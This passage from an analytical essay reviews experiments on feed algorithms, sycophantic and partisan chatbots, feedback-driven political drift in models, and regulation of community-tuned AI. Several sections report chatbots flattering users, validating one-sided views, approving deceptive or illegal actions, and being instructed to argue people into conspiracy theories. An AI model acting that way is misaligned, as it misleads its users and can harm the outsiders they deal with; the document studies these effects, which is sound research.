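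In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, the views of those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among the roughly 3,800 who started on the algorithm, switching to the chronological feed had no detectable effect. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization.

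Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users followed these accounts, so they would have kept seeing the activists' posts in a chronological feed. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. If so, the algorithm pushed the parties further apart on policy without making them dislike each other more.

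| Experiment | What changed | People | Length | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ro'ee Levy | Offer of news outlets from the other side rather than one's own | 17,635 | 2 months | Hostility 0.03 SD lower, no detectable change in opinions |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less content from like-minded sources on Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected, 0.12 SD or more ruled out |
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed on Facebook | About 23,000 | 3 months | None detected on polarization or attitudes |
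| Allcott and colleagues | Leaving Facebook in 2018 | About 1,700 | 4 weeks | Polarization index 0.16 SD lower |
| Broockman and Kalla | CNN instead of Fox News | 763 | 4 weeks | Some beliefs 5 to 13 percentage points different, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 SD |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted video recommendations | Nearly 9,000 | Short sessions | No consistent effect on policy views |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts on X | 727 | 7 days | 2.11 degrees warmer to the other party |
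| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts on X | 529 | 7 days | 2.48 degrees colder to the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | About 1,200 | 7 weeks | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative, no detectable change in hostility |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | About 3,800 | 7 weeks | None detected |

The conversion of Broockman and Kalla's result to standard deviations (SD) is approximate. Answers to a yes-or-no question have an SD of at most 50 percentage points, so a change of 5 points is at least 0.1 SD. If ratings of the other party have an SD of about 20 degrees, the changes that Piccardi and colleagues found are also about 0.1 SD. None of these effects is large. At 0.1 SD, a randomly chosen person from the treated group would score higher than one from the control group about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there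 were no effect.

### Agreement and hostility

The Facebook and X experiments may have found different results because they changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues chose which posts to remove by who had published them. This removed much friendly chat but very little abuse, since posts that Facebook's software classed as uncivil fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of what people saw. Piccardi and colleagues chose posts by what they said about opponents and about democracy, and removed nine in ten of the hostile ones. If that explains the difference, hearing mostly from one's own side does little to make people dislike the other side, while hearing one's own side attack the other does more.

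This would matter a good deal for communities that tune their own AI. An assistant that shares a congregation's outlook and speaks politely of everyone else resembles the like-minded friends on Facebook, while one that calls outsiders bigots or dupes is closer to the posts the extension inserted. The evidence gives outsiders more reason to worry about the second kind, even if both give the same answers about scripture.

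Following a community's own stated preferences might even reduce hostility. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected posts from 806 Twitter users' feeds and asked the users about each one. Twitter's algorithm, which predicts what people will click on and reply to, selected more posts hostile to the reader's political opponents than a chronological feed did. Readers said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, but more of the posts may have matched readers' views. A vegan group that deliberately decided how its assistant should talk might likewise end up with more agreement and less abuse.

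### What trials of individuals miss

All these experiments compared individuals whose media had changed with individuals whose media had not, while everything else around them stayed the same. The trial by Nyhan and colleagues involved about one in 10,000 American Facebook users, so a participant's friends, local newspaper and member of Congress carried on as before. If Facebook changed the feed for everyone, politicians and publishers might start writing different posts. Economists call such indirect changes *general equilibrium* effects, and Milli and colleagues note that the chronological feed experiment could not measure them. Solomon Messing, a political scientist, adds that algorithms that suggest friends, pages and groups may divide people into separate networks. A trial that only rearranges posts does not change those networks.

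Spillovers can also distort the comparison between users and non-users. Suppose half the members of an animal-rights group get an assistant that makes them 4 degrees colder towards farmers. They talk to the other half, who become 1 degree colder as a result. A researcher who compares the two halves and treats the second as unaffected by the assistant will report an effect of 3 degrees, which understates the effect on users and misses the effect on the people they talked to.

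That error was probably tiny in the Facebook trials, because participants were so thinly scattered that few of them can have known each other. It would be serious in a trial inside one congregation, where everyone knows each other. But even the scattered trials don't measure how Facebook affects people through friends who use it. People who left Facebook for four weeks still talked to such friends, and so did people who stayed, so whatever Facebook did to both groups through those friends cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. That effect is the one that matters to outsiders to a community's AI, who are in the same position as people without a Facebook account.

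A seven-week experiment is also weak evidence about the effects of watching one channel for ten years. The results on X suggest that switching something on can have an effect even when switching it off has none. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because they thought it unethical to increase it, and they acknowledge that an increase might polarize people more than a decrease would depolarize them. A community that introduces a belief-reinforcing AI is increasing such content, so trials that reduced it may understate the effect.

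### Facebook's emergency measures

The results of a feed experiment can depend heavily on its baseline, as a dispute about the 2020 trials shows. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election to limit false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which affected the ordinary algorithmic feed used as the control condition in the chronological feed experiment.

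Guess and colleagues reported that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Some readers took this to mean that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after election day and stayed lower until March 2021. They think the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the difference that Guess and colleagues found.

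A rough calculation suggests that an unaltered algorithm would have shown people 32 percent fewer items from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did, rather than 41 percent fewer. For every 100 such items on the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed 59. The changes could have applied for 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If they cut such items by 24 percent on those days, they reduced the total by about 13 percent, and an unaltered algorithm would have shown about 68. This assumes that people saw the same amount every day. It also assumes that both teams meant the same thing by "untrustworthy", which they did not. Bagchi and colleagues also say that there may have been a surge of false claims around the election, which might increase their estimate of the drop.

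Guess and colleagues defended their conclusions in a published reply. They had already said in the original paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system. The dispute is mainly about what people saw. It weakens the finding that switching off the algorithm made no difference to polarization, because the algorithm was working better than usual at the time and participants may have had less to gain by leaving it. It doesn't show that the algorithm changed anyone's attitudes. Meta decided on the changes and has never published the timing of most of them, which is a good reason to value the experiments that researchers ran on X without X's involvement.

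### People who never saw the feed

None of these experiments surveyed the participants' relatives, neighbours or colleagues, so the results are only a starting point for estimating effects on outsiders. Suppose 5 percent of a country's adults used assistants that made them 2.5 degrees colder towards their opponents. The national average would fall by 0.125 degrees, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. Outsiders' feelings would not have changed, and they would be worse off only if the users treated them differently. In a small town where 60 percent of adults belonged to a community that used these assistants, the average would fall by 1.5 degrees, and a family in the minority would deal with members at the school, the bank and the surgery.

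A small average effect can also hide large changes in a few people. If an assistant made one member in a hundred violent and did not affect the rest, a survey of attitudes would find almost no average change, and the victims would probably be people outside the community.

Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz came closer to measuring these effects in *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021). They studied attacks on refugees in Germany and posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the right-wing party Alternative for Germany. In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in towns where more people used Facebook. That link largely disappeared during local internet failures and wider Facebook outages. Towns with many Facebook users differ from other towns in many ways, but those differences remain during an outage, so the results make it more likely that Facebook contributed to the attacks. The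 study doesn't show that Facebook created the hatred or which attackers had read which posts.

The refugees were complete outsiders, who had not joined the page and could be attacked without ever reading it. The method could work for a community's AI if the AI had enough users. Chatbots also go offline without warning, and a researcher who knew the dates of the outages could check whether members' abusive posts about outsiders, or complaints about members' conduct, became rarer on those days.

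## What experiments on agreeing and partisan AI show

A news feed selects from what other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes a new reply to each user and can agree with whatever that user has just said. Researchers call an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user *sycophancy*. General chatbots are already somewhat sycophantic, and a community that tunes an AI to affirm its beliefs deliberately makes it more so, at least on the subjects the community cares about. Like the feed experiments, nearly all the studies of sycophantic chatbots measured only the people who used them.

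### A flattering adviser

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants in which a sycophantic chatbot drew people's decisions closer together on average. Of the 249 researchers surveyed for the paper, 82.3 percent had expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they were already leaning.

Each participant faced ten decisions from a set of thirty, of kinds economists often study, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, or whether to support a public policy. After reading each problem, participants said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without any chat, while others first talked to an ordinary language model or to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions.

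The ordinary model was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations (SD) compared with no chat. The more sycophantic version was far more one-sided, and it left a gap not detectably different from that without a chat. So flattery reduced agreement, but the information in the replies increased it by at least as much. For example, someone inclined to put all her money into shares might be told that the plan is bold and then learn how much she could lose. The ordinary model also made people more accurate, by 0.12 SD, on questions with a right answer.

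These results suggest that the effect of a community's AI depends on what members would have used instead. Even a very sycophantic AI may leave their decisions about as far apart as before if they would have used no AI, but members who would have asked a general chatbot lose most or all of its moderating effect.

A community's AI could also be worse than the sycophantic model in this experiment. That model was told to be more agreeable but could still draw on everything it had learned, whereas a natural-health group can tell its assistant never to cite a vaccine trial. The experiment's task, dividing money with a stranger, is also unlike deciding whether a doctor is lying, and each conversation took place in a single sitting.

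Participants found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that the ordinary model's sycophancy was typical of the market. Companies may therefore have little to gain from making their models more flattering. This is less reassuring about congregations and political networks, which have other reasons to want an assistant that agrees with them.

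### One-sided facts

Experiments on political opinions give more cause for concern. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. After brief conversations with chatbots that validated their opinions, people held those opinions more strongly and with more certainty. PsyPost's *sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers' warning that such systems risk creating AI "echo chambers", and notes that the work had not yet been peer reviewed.

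The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. Attitudes sometimes changed, but only when the model had explicit instructions to be sycophantic or to challenge the user. A belief-reinforcing AI has instructions of this kind, so the results for models with such instructions are probably a better guide to its effects than the results for ordinary chatbots.

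Rathje and colleagues attribute the more extreme attitudes mainly to one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment of the conversations to validation. If they are right, an assistant that praises a member's questions about fluoride but answers them fully may do little damage, and less than one that offers no praise but lists only the alarming studies.

Experiments on conspiracy theories show that a chatbot's arguments can strengthen or weaken people's belief in them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A language model then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect persisted two months later.

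Costello and other colleagues later tested the reverse in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). They recruited people who were undecided about a conspiracy theory and told the model to argue for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered it. A further conversation correcting the false claims undid the increase, and the model was much less persuasive in favor of the theories when told to use only accurate information.

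These people were undecided, so they are a poor guide to how much an AI would change a committed member's beliefs. If someone rates her belief that the Moon landings were faked at 95 out of 100, her rating can rise by only 5 points. A community's AI may have more effect on a member who has begun to doubt. It gives her reasons to stay, when a general chatbot might have talked her out of the theory. Her family then misses the correction she would have passed on to them, even though the AI has not made her more extreme.

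### A chatbot with a party

People usually agree with members of their own party, so it is hard to tell whether agreement or party affects hostility. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to pick a political issue and write down their position. Each person then exchanged a few messages with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

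Before the conversations, the average gap between people's feelings towards the two parties was 47.5 degrees on the 100-degree thermometer. The chatbot most like a community's own AI shared the user's party and agreed with them. Compared with people who talked to that chatbot, those whose own party's chatbot disagreed with them ended with a gap 3.12 degrees smaller. An opposing-party chatbot that agreed with the user reduced the gap by 5.29 degrees.

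A chatbot from their own side that disagreed with them made people cooler towards their own party, while an opposing chatbot that agreed with them made them warmer towards the other party. Neither changed people's opinions on the issue. When the researchers surveyed participants again at least four weeks later, the effects on feelings had disappeared.

Kim and colleagues had no group that skipped the conversation. Their results show that users were less hostile after talking with other chatbots than with an agreeing chatbot from their own party, but not whether the agreeing chatbot raised hostility, lowered it or had no effect. If it had no effect, a community member who uses one has only missed a chance to like her opponents better. Outsiders might regret that, but they were not entitled to the improvement in her attitude.

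*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) did include comparison groups. In one of its five studies, 679 Democrats either talked to a chatbot playing a typical Republican, argued with a chatbot about cats and dogs, or played the video game Space Invaders. Those who talked to the simulated Republican then rated their warmth toward Republicans at an average of 29.2 degrees, compared with about 17 in each of the other groups. In a later, similar study, most of the effect disappeared within a week.

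The warming seems to have come more from information than from friendliness. Democrats had greatly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying environmentally friendly products, and the chatbot corrected them. The chatbot also understated Republicans' views, scoring 3.08 on a five-point scale of environmental concern, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. It still helped because the Democrats' guesses were even further from the truth.

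A member may well ask her community's assistant what atheists think of churchgoers, or what farmers think of vegans. Even a slightly unfair answer could improve her view of the group she asks about if her existing view is less fair. An answer harsher than her existing view would worsen it, and such answers are likely if the community's system prompt describes outsiders as enemies.

### Choosing a chatbot by party

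Most of these experiments assigned people to a chatbot. Outside the laboratory, people choose their own, and their politics affects the choice. Michael Heseltine and colleagues tested this in a 2026 working paper, *Political identity drives choice of large language models*, whose main results are reported in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026). They had 1,884 Americans judge answers from four AI systems and then choose one to use, with payment for accurate answers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The parties' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in the first task and by 19.9 points in a later, paid one.

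Most people (71 percent) also returned to a model they had preferred before. Törnberg and colleagues' figures imply a rate of about 77 percent among participants who saw the systems' brand names and 65 percent among those who saw neutral labels. Part of the loyalty is therefore to the brand, though people may also return to a system because its answers were good.

People can sort themselves by politics more strongly when chatbots' political leanings are more obvious. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), people could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot, each restricted to particular web sources. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4 percent of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. *@Grok Is This True?*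 reports that X users who ask Grok to check a post are more often Republicans, while those who ask Perplexity are more often Democrats.

Andrew Hall found that Americans prefer neutral answers, but a person can like balance in an answer and still pick the AI brand that people like her trust.

### Training two copies on opposite feedback

Companies train later versions of their models on user ratings. If Democrats and Republicans use different models, each model may learn from different people and move towards their views. The growing difference between the models could then sort users further by their politics. Törnberg and colleagues call this possible feedback loop a "centrifugal alignment spiral".

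To test whether feedback can do this, they trained two copies of the same model. One copy received feedback from an audience of 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, and the other from the reverse. A program, not people, generated the feedback from Pew Research Center surveys. The model wrote eight candidate answers to a survey question. A simulated Republican then preferred the answer that real Republicans had chosen most often and rejected the one they had chosen least often. A simulated Democrat did the same with Democrats' answers.

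The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on subjects that divide the parties. They repeated the whole procedure five times for each of three models. On average, the copies chose different answers on 12.1 percent of questions for Mistral, 20.6 percent for GPT-OSS and 40.9 percent for Qwen. In every run, the copy given mostly Democratic feedback chose answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. Qwen's copies differed almost as often on subjects that the researchers had left out of the training, such as foreign policy. Mistral and GPT-OSS carried their new leanings over to these subjects less consistently.

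Törnberg and colleagues describe the 90/10 split as a *stress test*, an extreme case meant to show whether an effect exists rather than how large it is in practice. The parties' choices in the paid task differed by about 20 points. As a rough illustration, if two equally large parties choose between two models, and 60 percent of Democrats but 40 percent of Republicans choose the first, each model's audience is split 60/40. A 90/10 split would require a gap of 80 points.

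The simulated audiences were also more united than real ones. If 55 percent of Republicans favour one answer and 45 percent another, every simulated Republican prefers the first. Gentler training had much less effect: copies of Qwen differed on 3.1 percent of questions and copies of Mistral on 3.8 percent. Some of these differences were probably due to chance, but the researchers did not train pairs of copies on the same feedback in the main experiment, which would have helped show how many.

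For Grok and Claude, the figures of 12 to 41 percent are probably much too high as estimates of the effect of users' politics. For a community's own AI, the audience split may be too mild. If a creationist church lets only members rate its assistant, for example, the audience may be close to 100/0.

### Pooled feedback

Companies could weaken the effect by training their models on feedback from everyone's users. Törnberg and colleagues tried this with a smaller version of Qwen, replacing a growing share of each copy's own feedback with feedback pooled from the whole population. The share of questions on which the copies differed fell from 31.9 percent with no pooling to 16.9 percent when half the feedback was pooled and 3.8 percent when all of it was. They ran each condition only once, so the exact figures matter less than the steady fall. The remaining 3.8 percent gives some idea of how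 much two copies can differ by chance.

Pooling replaces the preferences of one audience with those of the whole population. The model is still not neutral, because somebody has to decide whom the population includes and how much each group counts. A Muslim or Jewish minority could find that a pooled model suits it badly, and that same complaint leads some communities to build their own AI.

A community that leaves a general chatbot can also change it for the people who stay. This kind of epistemic spillover needs no conversation between members and outsiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people rate a chatbot's answers. Half have a political position of −0.4 and half of +0.4, on a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), so their average is zero. If 200 of the conservatives leave for their own AI, the average among those who remain is

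(5,000 × −0.4 + 4,800 × 0.4) ÷ 9,800 = −0.008.

That is too small to matter. If 2,000 conservatives leave, the average becomes −0.1, and a model that learns from the remaining users would move in that direction for everyone. An outsider who has never heard of the community's AI would get slightly different answers because of it. She would have trouble calling this a harm, though, because nobody is obliged to give a company ratings.

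### What the simulation assumes

No experiment can easily follow years of choosing, rating and retraining, so Törnberg and colleagues simulated them with 5,000 users and four models. In each round, users tend to choose the model closest to their own politics. Each model then moves a little towards the average position of its users, while a second force, which stands for a company's efforts to keep its model stable, pulls it back towards the centre:

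new position = old position + 0.05 × (users' average − old position) − 0.01 × old position.

A model at zero whose users average 0.32, the average of a 90/10 audience in this simulation, moves by 0.05 × 0.32 = 0.016 in the first round. If its users never changed, it would settle at about 0.27, where the pull towards their average balances the pull to the centre. With a pull to the centre five times as strong, it would settle at 0.16. But its users do change. As the model moves right, it attracts more conservatives and loses liberals, which raises the average it is moving towards. In the simulation, small initial differences between the models grew, and models that began slightly to the right of the others generally stayed there.

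Whether this happens depends heavily on how much users care about a model's politics, which the researchers could not measure directly. A 20-point gap in choices could mean that people react strongly to small political differences between models or weakly to larger ones. The main simulations set the strength of this preference near the top of the plausible range, and other plausible values produced no growth. The simulation also leaves out price and quality, and its rounds do not represent any particular length of time. Nobody has yet asked people to choose between the two retrained copies, so it is unknown whether users would notice the difference.

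A community that tunes its own AI can choose the AI's views from the first day, without needing a spiral. The simulation is more useful for judging whether general chatbots will remain a common reference point for everyone else.

### Different answers from the same chatbot

Even if everyone keeps using one chatbot, they may get different answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue that standard tests of political bias partly measure how models adapt to the kind of person who seems to be asking. In an exploratory test, Törnberg and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, with each user's party stated. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19 to 24 percent of questions, but Qwen did so on only 3 to 4 percent.

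A model's stated position can also shift towards the user's during a conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people consider controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement and others debated with a chatbot. The people hardly changed their minds, but the chatbot moved towards their positions, and it moved further when it had personal information about them.

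A chatbot that agrees with each user could erode common knowledge in a way that is hard to notice. Two neighbours who disagree about a new bypass might each ask the same chatbot and hear that they have a good point. Each may then assume that the chatbot also told the other neighbour that this view was right, and that the other is ignoring it. With a community's own assistant, an outsider at least knows that members are using a different source.

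### Studies that look past the user

A few studies have examined how chatbots affect the way users treat other people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven leading models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. In one experiment, described in their 2025 preprint, participants recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight rounds with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

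The other person in the quarrel is much like an outsider, since she didn't choose the AI and may lose an apology because of it. But she took no part in the experiment, which recorded only what users said they intended to do. The researchers also compared only two chatbots, and did not test whether people who talked to no chatbot would have been more willing to apologise.

Lira Luttges and colleagues gave participants a choice with real consequences. They could talk for three minutes with a real supporter of the other party or spend three minutes thinking about their own death. Among those who had just discussed immigration with a chatbot playing a supporter of the other party, 67 percent chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent of those who had chatted about cats and dogs. A chatbot can therefore make people slightly more willing to meet their opponents. No one has run the same test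 with a chatbot that disparages those opponents.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, also observed a conversation with another person. They asked 83 students whether economic growth helps protect the environment. Each student first discussed the question with a chatbot that always agreed with them, always disagreed or gave both sides, and then with a person who disagreed with them.

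The students who had heard only agreement expressed agreement with the person most often, in 49 percent of their replies, compared with 39 percent after the balanced chatbot and 31 percent after the opposing one. Open disagreement was about equally rare in all three groups. The difference in agreement may arise because people copy the manner of whoever they have just talked to.

The study can't show what an outsider would come to believe, because the other person was a research assistant who followed a script and had instructions to work towards a consensus. The topic was also unlikely to make anyone angry. The measure of opinion change was noisy, because a third of the students changed their stated position after talking to the chatbot that always agreed with them, which is hard to explain as persuasion.

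### Reddit after ChatGPT

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study using comments that people posted for their own reasons. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, they analysed millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They scored each comment's politics by comparing its words and phrases with those that members of Congress use in speeches.

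After the release, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative. The change was large enough to move a typical author into the most extreme 30 percent of their own side. Comments also became less hostile, with the typical comment about as polite as the politest fifth had been before.

Wang and colleagues could not see who had used ChatGPT, so they estimated its use from features such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the post they were replying to. This made replies to political allies more extreme and, to a lesser extent, replies to opponents milder. Extremity increased mainly among people who posted rarely, who also showed the most signs of using AI. Politeness improved more widely, including in comments that seemed to be written entirely by people.

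If the estimates are right, those polite human comments are the closest thing yet to a measured spillover from a chatbot to people who weren't using it, and the effect was beneficial. But a comment that someone wrote with ChatGPT and then edited might be misclassified as human. Chatbots also write more formally than most Reddit users, so their comments may contain more of the phrases politicians use and score as more partisan without expressing a stronger opinion. The researchers ran several checks against other explanations, such as the midterm elections that month. The results don't show what readers came to believe, and ChatGPT is a general product rather than an AI that a community tuned to its own beliefs.

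The experiment in *@Grok Is This True?* measured readers' beliefs after showing AI fact-checks to some of 1,592 Americans. They hadn't asked for the fact-checks, much as someone scrolling through X might come across a bot's reply. The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when told that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when told it came from Perplexity. A bot's public replies can therefore change the minds of people who never consulted it, but a partisan reputation may limit whose minds it changes. The experiment tested corrections, so it doesn't show how persuasive a false reply would be.

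### A rough estimate for outsiders

None of these studies measured how much of a change in a chatbot's users reaches the people around them. The following estimate is only an illustration, with assumed values throughout. Suppose 2 percent of people use a belief-reinforcing AI, which shifts their opinion on some question by 0.2 SD. Each user talks about it with five outsiders, and each of those outsiders takes on a fifth of the user's shift. The average shift among outsiders is then

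(2 ÷ 98) × 5 × 0.2 × ⅕ = 0.004 SD.

The fraction 2 ÷ 98 is the number of users per outsider. The assumed shift of 0.2 SD is fairly generous, because Conlon and Schwardmann found that the gap between two sides narrowed by 0.22 SD, so each side moved only about half that far. If a community's AI had the same effect as the ordinary chatbot in their study, the spillover would be smaller and would reduce polarization.

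| What changes | Calculation | Average shift among outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | (2 ÷ 98) × 5 × 0.2 × ⅕ | 0.004 SD |
| 10 percent of people use the AI | (10 ÷ 90) × 5 × 0.2 × ⅕ | 0.022 SD |
| Outsiders take on half the shift | (2 ÷ 98) × 5 × 0.2 × ½ | 0.010 SD |
| Half of outsiders see a public bot and shift by 0.02 SD | ½ × 0.02 | 0.010 SD on top of any other effect |

An effect of 0.004 SD is far too small for a survey to detect, but it isn't always negligible. If a city had 50,000 outsiders who were evenly divided on a question, with their opinions spread in a bell curve, a shift of 0.004 SD would move about 80 of them to the other side. That is roughly the number who could have changed the result of the vote on the flood barrier. The effect is also uneven, because at most about one outsider in ten hears from a member, and those who do shift by 0.04 SD.

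The formula is unreliable where members are the majority. In a town where 60 percent of people use the AI, each outsider would hear from seven or eight members on average, and the formula gives a shift of 0.3 SD, more than the members themselves moved. The eighth person to make the same argument probably adds little, though the outsider may still feel much more pressure to go along with her neighbours than she would in a city.

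The average effect on outsiders can also be zero while their views move further apart. Suppose half the outsiders who hear from members already lean the members' way and move 0.04 SD towards them, while the other half take offence and move 0.04 SD away. The average stays the same, but the two halves are now 0.08 SD further apart. The laboratory experiment on partisan news and conversation gives some reason to expect outsiders to respond differently from one another, since its effects depended on whether the group included people from both parties.

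The estimate also covers only one conversation. If every outsider who shifted talked to five more people, and each of them took on a fifth of that shift, each further round would add another 0.004 SD, because five times one fifth is one. That product works like the reproduction number of a disease. If people took on only a tenth of the shift each time, every round would add half as much as the one before, and the effect would soon fade. Second-hand claims are probably less persuasive, but a good story about a corrupt doctor may lose very little in retelling.

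A public bot changes the calculation most, because its reach doesn't depend on how many members there are or whom they know. But the last row of the table assumes an enormous audience. Arya's replies on X had about 9 million impressions within a few weeks. Even if each impression had reached a different American adult, that would be about 3.5 percent of American adults, and shifting each of those people by 0.02 SD would move the national average by 0.0007 SD. On these assumptions, a bot with that audience would affect outsiders across the country less than the members' conversations do in the starting case.

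## From harm to limits on a community's AI

A natural-health group whose chatbot calls honey safe for babies may harm a neighbour's child, but that alone doesn't mean anyone should restrict the chatbot. Mill warned that harm to others can justify interference but doesn't always.

Many courts weigh restrictions with a test called *proportionality*. A restriction passes if it reduces the harm, if no milder measure would reduce it as much, and if the benefit outweighs the burden on the people it restricts. In the invented example of advice about babies, closing the group's chatbot would prevent only 2 of the 30 errors a year if members went back to the group's newsletter. If 12 of the 30 errors concerned honey, making the group correct the chatbot's answer about honey would prevent those 12, and members could keep using the chatbot.

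Companies, as well as governments, can impose limits. X can label or remove a bot's account, and a model provider can refuse to serve a community. Such a refusal usually burdens the community less than a law would, because the community can switch to a competitor, but for the same reason the refusal may be less effective.

### How much room communities should have

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas is among those who would give communities the most freedom. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures a free society as a sea with many islands, each under its own authority. He argues that people care most about being able to live as their conscience requires. In his view, a group has authority over its members only because they accept it. As long as they are free to leave, the state should not interfere, even if liberals find the group's rules oppressive. On this view, a congregation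 would be allowed to run an AI that teaches Genesis as history and never mentions fossils.

William Galston also starts from a presumption in favour of communities. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), he defends *expressive liberty*, the freedom to live by one's deepest beliefs about what gives life meaning. But he lets the state override it to protect life, to ensure that children develop normally, and to give people the understanding they need to take part in society. He would therefore have more reason than Kukathas to support state intervention if an assistant endangered babies.

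Critics think both give groups too much leeway. Brian Barry, in *Culture and Equality* (2001), accepts that adults may run their associations as they like if members can leave without excessive hardship, but he sees little reason to exempt a group from a justified general law because of its culture. Susan Moller Okin argued that the people who may most need the right to leave are the least able to use it, such as a girl with little schooling and no friends outside the group. An assistant that keeps telling her that outsiders lie would make it even harder for her to leave.

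Most of this dispute is about how groups treat their own members. Kukathas holds that communities should leave one another alone, so even his theory gives a community little claim to mislead its neighbours. Claims to autonomy are much stronger for an assistant that tells members how to live than for a bot that tells strangers what happened in history.

### Labels on public bots

Gab's chatbot, Arya, answers strangers on X, and many readers won't know who runs it. X could add a note under each reply stating that Gab built the bot to reflect Gab's outlook. Brookings reports a similar suggestion from Stanford researchers, who want companies to label slanted answers as non-neutral. The European Commission's election guidance, *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), recommends clear labels on government-controlled accounts and fact-checkers' labels on disinformation.

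A label naming the owner requires no judgment about what is true and leaves the reply in place, but its effect is uncertain. In one experiment, Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they learned that a fact-check came from Grok, so Gab's name may put off some readers and win over others. Fact-check labels can also mislead. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate.

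Labels naming a bot's owner still seem worth requiring because they are such a small burden. The rule should cover every bot tuned to a worldview. If X labelled Gab's bot and a mosque's but not a vegan group's, the label would look like an accusation.

### Public answers and private ones

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, proposes limits on how far an AI should adapt to its users. The AI may freely adapt its tone, length and level of detail. On topics that involve values, it may adapt if users can see and control how it does so. Factual accuracy and safety information should be the same for everyone, because mistakes in them can affect other people.

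That reason doesn't support such a strict rule for every private conversation. When the flat-earth club's members rehearse their arguments with a chatbot at home, the false claims may never affect anyone else. Enforcing accuracy there would also mean reading what members type, including questions about their marriages and illnesses. Anyone can check a public bot's replies without intruding on its users, so it makes sense to hold a community to a higher standard of accuracy when its AI addresses strangers.

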